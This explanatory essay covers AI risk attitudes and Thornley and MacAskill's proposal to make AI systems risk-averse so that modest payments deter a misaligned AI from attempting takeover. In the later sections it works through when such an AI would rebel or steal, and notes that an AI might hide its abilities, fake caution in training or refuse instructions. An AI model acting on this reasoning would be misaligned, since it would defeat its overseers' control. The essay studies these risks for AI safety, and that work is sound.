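So far we have considered an AI serving one client at a time, but its developer chooses for all of its clients. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, illustrates the difference with a rescue centre that can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would save the one, and Thoma thinks that this is neither irrational nor immoral. But a designer who settles a hundred such cases at once is choosing between saving 100 people for certain and saving 150 on average, with less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving fewer than 100. From the designer's position, any attitude other than risk neutrality looks unreasonable.

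A self-driving car may have to choose between a 0.3% chance of killing one person and a 0.1% chance of killing two. Over 100,000 such choices, the first option causes about 300 deaths and the second about 200. A cautious driver might still choose the first, to rule out killing two people. Thoma concludes that a car acting for its driver should allow for that preference, but one acting for its designers or regulators should not.

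The designer's argument requires the cases to be independent, as Thoma stipulates, but one model used by millions can easily break this condition. Suppose a million clients each have 100, and the same AI takes the first gamble for all of them. It might find each client a separate bet or put them all into the same asset.

| | A million separate bets | One shared bet |
|---|---|---|
| Each client's chance of ending with 10 | 50% | 50% |
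| Average wealth afterwards | About 115 | 220 or 10, with even chances |
| Value to Dick if all the clients pool their results | About 115 | 47 |

Each client faces the same odds whether the AI makes a separate bet for each client or one shared bet for all of them, so a suitability check on one client can't tell the two cases apart. If the bets are separate, insurance or taxes could in principle share the winnings and leave everybody better off. If a shared bet fails, every client loses and there are no winners to compensate them. Even separate bets help the losers only if somebody actually shares the winnings, so a designer can't justify gambling with clients' savings by the average outcome alone.

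Letting users choose their own risk settings wouldn't remove this problem, because they would still share the model's forecasts. If a hundred foundations consult a hundred advisers whose priors for projects like B range from 1% to 10%, some will fund A and some B. If they all consult one model, they may all make the same choice, and if its prior is wrong, it could be a century before anyone finds out. Clatterbuck and colleagues point to shared reactions as a further danger, citing the sudden market crashes that happen when fast automated traders respond to one another. They also worry that a few companies' models will in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make separately, and voters can't remove a model that takes more risk than they like.

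Society therefore has little reason to overrule a client's taste for risk when any loss would fall on that client alone. But it has good reason to limit how many clients one model commits to the same bet, and the risks that a user's agent imposes on strangers. A regulator could do this without choosing anyone's risk attitude, for example by capping the total that one model's clients may stake on a single event, or by requiring developers to test what happens when all copies of a model make the same mistake.

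Such limits would not settle who is to blame for bad outcomes. If the rescue centre follows the designer's rule and saves no one, someone dies whom it could certainly have saved. The local staff may think the decision was wrong, and from their position it could be. Thoma thinks it unfair to hold users responsible for choices that they couldn't control and that make sense only across many cases. If designers or regulators insist on risk neutrality for the sake of the total outcome, they should also answer for the individual cases in which it goes badly.

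## Making AI systems risk-averse on purpose

An AI that manages a client's savings should take risks that suit the client. It may also control resources of its own, such as money or computing time, and it can have a different attitude to risking those. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, the philosophers Thornley and MacAskill (2026) argue that developers should try to make AI systems risk-averse about their own resources, whatever risks their principals want them to take on the principals' behalf.

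Making an AI risk-averse is a precaution in case it turns out misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Suppose an AI secretly wants only to make paperclips. If it starts making them openly, its developers will modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by trying to escape and seize control, even if it will probably fail. Paying the AI and letting it spend the money as it likes would give it something to lose. But if it is risk-neutral and thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of success, its developers would have to offer it more than half the universe. They wouldn't be willing to offer that much, and the AI probably wouldn't believe them if they did.

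### Why $394 can beat the universe

Thornley and MacAskill recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). The utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and α (alpha) sets how cautious it is. Utility climbs towards 1 but never reaches it. If α is 0.01, $100 has a utility of 0.63, $394 has 0.98, and the whole universe has practically 1. So the universe is only about 2% better than $394.

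In the main example, the AI thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of success, and a failed one would leave it with nothing. It also thinks there is only a 51% chance that its developers will pay what they promise.

1. Rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.
2. Cooperating for a promised payment of x dollars has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)).
3. Cooperating is better if e^(−0.01x) is below 0.01/0.51, which means that x must be above 100 × ln 51, or about $393.18.

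An offer of $394 is therefore enough, however large the prize for a takeover. In general, if the AI assigns probability p to payment and q to takeover, the offer must exceed (1/α) × ln(p/(p − q)). The table uses this formula with α = 0.01.

| Chance of successful takeover | Chance of payment | Offer needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | $22 |
| 50% | 90% | $82 |
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 90% | 95% | $295 |
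| 99% | 99.9% | $471 |
| 99% | 98% | No offer is enough |

The $394 covers all the AI's future pay, which comes to about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts later payments at 10% a year. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times more, because developers may misjudge how cautious the AI is and because future AIs may have interests that matter morally. They would also pay every running copy of a model, in case the copies don't care about each other's pay.

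Other cautious utility functions would work less well. Harriet's also has an upper limit, but the payment she would need to cooperate depends on her wealth. If she faced the same choice and kept her savings when a takeover failed, she would want 50 times her savings, which is $50,000 if she has $1,000 and $50 million if she has $1 million. An AI with CARA would want $394 in both cases, because existing wealth shrinks the gap between its utility and the maximum of 1 by the same factor for every option. It wouldn't become more willing to take risks as it got richer, and its trainers wouldn't need to know how rich it thought it was.

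These preferences would be bizarre in a person. With α at 0.01, the AI refuses any coin toss that could lose it $70, however much it could win. Rabin treated such refusals as absurd, but they are what makes the AI cheap to deter. Thornley and MacAskill see nothing that would push a capable AI to abandon these preferences, though it might notice how odd they are. The preferences satisfy the four axioms, so the usual money pumps don't work on the AI. Unlike Buchak's agents, it doesn't become bolder when it expects many such bets, because it meets the condition of Samuelson's theorem at every level of wealth. This is a good reply to the charge of inconsistency, but an AI could still drop a consistent preference if its other desires counted against it.

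### How much caution is too much

Greater risk aversion makes an AI less likely to attempt a takeover but more likely to steal. Suppose the AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. If α, its level of risk aversion, is 0.01, it cooperates, because stealing has an expected utility of only 0.09, compared with about 0.50 for cooperating. If α is above about 0.072, it steals the $10.

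A much less cautious AI could still cooperate. With α at 0.000001, it is nearly risk-neutral about bets of $1,000 and would cooperate for about $3.9 million. Thornley and MacAskill think developers could afford this for a very capable system, which leaves them a wide range of α to aim for.

The range is narrower if the AI has something better to steal. Thornley and MacAskill's own example AI, with α at 0.01, would steal $100 at the same 99% odds. The theft has an expected utility of 0.63, while a 51% chance of any payment, however large, has at most 0.51, so a bigger offer wouldn't change its choice. The AI would have to be surer of being paid or less sure of getting away with the theft. To make AIs surer of being paid, they suggest a long record of real payments, channels on which developers never make fake offers, and charitable trusts with a legal duty to pay.

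### Working for someone less cautious

An AI this cautious would be a poor adviser if it treated the foundation's benefits like its own money. But the foundation can tie the AI's pay to results in a way that cancels out its caution. Thornley and MacAskill compare this to hedge funds, where traders are cautious with their own wealth but get bonuses that encourage them to be closer to risk-neutral with the fund's money.

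Suppose the foundation wants a risk-neutral choice between projects A and B. If it pays the AI $1 for each unit of benefit, A earns the AI $100 for certain, with a utility of 0.63, and B gives it a 10% chance of $5,000, with an expected utility of 0.10, so the AI picks A. But the foundation could instead pay about $1 for 100 units and $69 for 5,000 units. These payments have utilities of 0.01 and 0.5, in proportion to the benefit. A then has an expected utility of 0.01 and B has 0.05, so the AI picks B even though its risk aversion hasn't changed.

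This works only if somebody can measure the result. For work that is hard to judge, such as research on AI alignment, Thornley and MacAskill suggest audits, criticism by other AIs, and payment once people can evaluate the work. The $394 becomes about $633 if payment has to wait five years, and about $5.4 million if it has to wait a century, as it would for project B. The AI would also have to believe that someone would still be there to pay it.

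Payment could also stop an AI from hiding its abilities. If solving some safety problem would cut an AI's chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%, a risk-neutral AI would require almost 2% of the universe to solve it, while the example AI would require $1.99.

### The AI that expects to win

The most serious problem is an AI that thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than its developers are to pay. No offer would stop it from rebelling, and risk aversion would make it favour the takeover as the safer bet. Thornley and MacAskill accept this but reply that less powerful AIs will probably come first, including the same AI earlier in its training. Such an AI might suspect that an apparent opportunity to take over was a test, or that monitors were watching it. Developers could pay it to reveal its real goals and to help align its successors.

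The proposal mostly gives developers more time, and its value depends on how they use that time. If an AI went quickly from doubting that it would succeed to being sure of it, developers might have little opportunity to make a deal.

Thornley and MacAskill also answer several smaller objections.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Pay gives a misaligned AI money to rebel with | The sums are tiny compared with the power such AIs will probably have anyway |
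| Outsiders could bribe it | It cares more about credible offers than big ones, so outsiders it trusts less often can't outbid its developers |
| An AI that cares about money is dangerous | Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to want resources, so shaping that desire is more realistic than preventing it |
| Training for caution could change its character in other ways | Developers can test for this and add examples of good, cautious characters to the training data |
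| Controlling the world would make the future more predictable, which a cautious AI would like | A slightly higher payment outweighs this (23 cents more in their example) |

The last reply depends on very bad outcomes being rare enough. With α at 0.01, each further $100 of loss multiplies the harm to utility by about 2.7. If the probability of losses shrinks more slowly than that as they get larger, every option has an expected utility of minus infinity, and the formula can't rank them.

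Caution is more troubling in an AI that cares about the world as well as its pay. An AI that wants to improve human welfare, and is as cautious about welfare as about money, might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because of a tiny added risk of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. Paying the AI helps somewhat, because it could use the money to soften a catastrophe. If it is at least 90% sure that it could do so, it will accept instructions that make a catastrophe about ten times as likely, but for a thousandfold increase it would need to be 99.9% sure. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies not to combine CARA with the goal of maximising welfare. They think CARA fits better with following instructions within fixed rules.

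### Training on small gambles

Developers can't safely train an AI on real chances to take over the world, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope that the caution carries over to larger ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, mainly using Qwen3-8B, with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger than those in training. Thornley co-authored this study and the next one. The table shows how often the model chose the safe option when the stakes were astronomical.

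| Method | How it works | Safe choices |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model learns from worked answers by a cautious agent | About 70% |
| Tie training | The same, but some questions have two or three equally good options | About 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | The model learns from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering | Researchers push the model's internal state in a cautious direction | 39% |

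Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in other models but concluded that the caution isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. A model that chooses safely 70% of the time has only a 17% chance of doing so five times in a row, if the choices are independent. They also trained a model to score answers, and it rated cautious reasoning above neutral or overcautious reasoning 99.6% of the time, so recognising the right degree of caution seems to be much easier than acting on it.

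Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to give models a cautious character instead of training them on gambles. They used two Qwen models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and two of Google's Gemma models, with 12 and 31 billion.

1. They wrote a "constitution" of 8 to 13 first-person statements describing an agent with an α of 0.01. One of them tells the agent to follow a user's risk preferences when the user's money is at stake.
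2. They put the constitution in the instructions of one copy of the model, the teacher.
3. A second copy, the student, answered 960 open-ended prompts about decisions, on subjects from personal finance to charity grants, without seeing the constitution.
4. Training moved the student's word probabilities towards those the teacher would have given.

Unlike the test by Zhang and colleagues, the prompts never offered a menu of options with numerical probabilities. In one of the test's questions, an AI with $70,000 can take an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and loses everything otherwise. The second option has an expected gain almost 50 times as large, but an agent with an α of 0.01 takes the first because it carries a lower risk of losing everything.

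On this test the Gemma students roughly matched their teachers, while the Qwen students improved much less. The results changed when Dhoot and colleagues altered the format, for example by putting the choice inside a longer document, replacing the numbers with words like "likely", or asking the model to divide a budget. In the new formats, the best Qwen students chose with the right degree of caution 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for Qwen models trained directly on the gambles. On Gemma, direct training did as well or better. The comparison somewhat favours the character method, because it compares the best of twelve constitutions with a single run of each alternative.

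Statements in the constitution such as "I am risk-averse" worked better on all four models than procedures for particular situations, and adding worked examples usually made the models less cautious.

Caution about money carried over strongly to computing time in the Gemma models, but only weakly to lives saved and to money held for a user. The weak transfer could be a failure to generalise, but a model that had learned the constitution well would also be less cautious with a user's money, because the constitution reserves the model's caution for its own resources. The test suggested earlier for current models, in which the user's risk attitude is stated, would help distinguish these explanations.

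Some models learned to be cautious but not how cautious to be. In one set of questions, an agent with an α of 0.01 should take a favourable gamble that an agent with an α of 0.10 should refuse. The largest Gemma student answered these without calculating and was overcautious every time.

### A trait apart from skill

The training barely changed the models' skills. Average scores on a broad knowledge test stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original models' scores, and scores on a harder science test rose for three of the four. Dhoot and colleagues also trained control models with other constitutions, including one about a person who looks after a small town's mineral museum, and those models scored in the same range. Buchanan and Foster trained a small model to a chosen level of risk aversion. Together, these results suggest that developers can change a model's risk attitude without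 making it more or less capable. A model still needs some skill to hit an exact level of risk aversion, because it has to do the calculations.

Risk attitude is less separate from a model's other preferences. On questions about short-sighted rewards, all four models became more inclined to choose the short-sighted answer, and this was the largest consistent side effect. So training meant to change risk attitude also seems to have lowered the weight the models give to later benefits. That could make a model a worse adviser on long-range decisions if the shift reached its advice, which the study didn't test. Measures of power-seeking changed only modestly.

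Alignment training shifts models' risk attitudes as a side effect, and may be one source of current models' caution. Across 50 models, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) found in *AI as Decision-Maker* that a 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk. Developers who use alignment training will therefore influence their models' risk attitudes even if they never think about them.

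Developers might also want to adjust caution after training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model that takes the desired level of caution as an input. The risk here is a very bad reply, and the input is the share of its worst replies that the model should try to improve. Suppose nine replies out of ten score 8 and the tenth scores −20, for an average of 5.2. Training on all replies would favor this over scoring 4 every time, but training on only the worst tenth would favor the steady 4. Liu and colleagues varied the share during training and used a small extra network to turn it into changes in some of the model's weights. The resulting model came close to matching separate models trained for each level, and the method was more reliable than stating the level in the prompt.

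A similar control for gambles over money would suit an AI that takes risks for many different users. For the AI's own resources, the same control would be a weakness, because anyone who could turn down the caution could remove the protection. In their constitution, Dhoot and colleagues already instruct the model to adopt whatever α its developers or operator specify.

These experiments can't show whether caution would hold in an AI with a real chance of taking over. The models were small, the money was imaginary, and most of the questions stated the probabilities, which an AI deciding whether to rebel would not be given. A more capable AI with ambitious goals might also choose cautiously in training only to hide those goals. Thornley and MacAskill hope that developers can instil caution before an AI is able to deceive them, and cite an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o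 choose cautiously. They also want developers to use real payments, since capable AIs would probably recognise fake ones. As one test, they propose training an AI on prizes below $1,000 and then offering it gambles worth up to $100,000.
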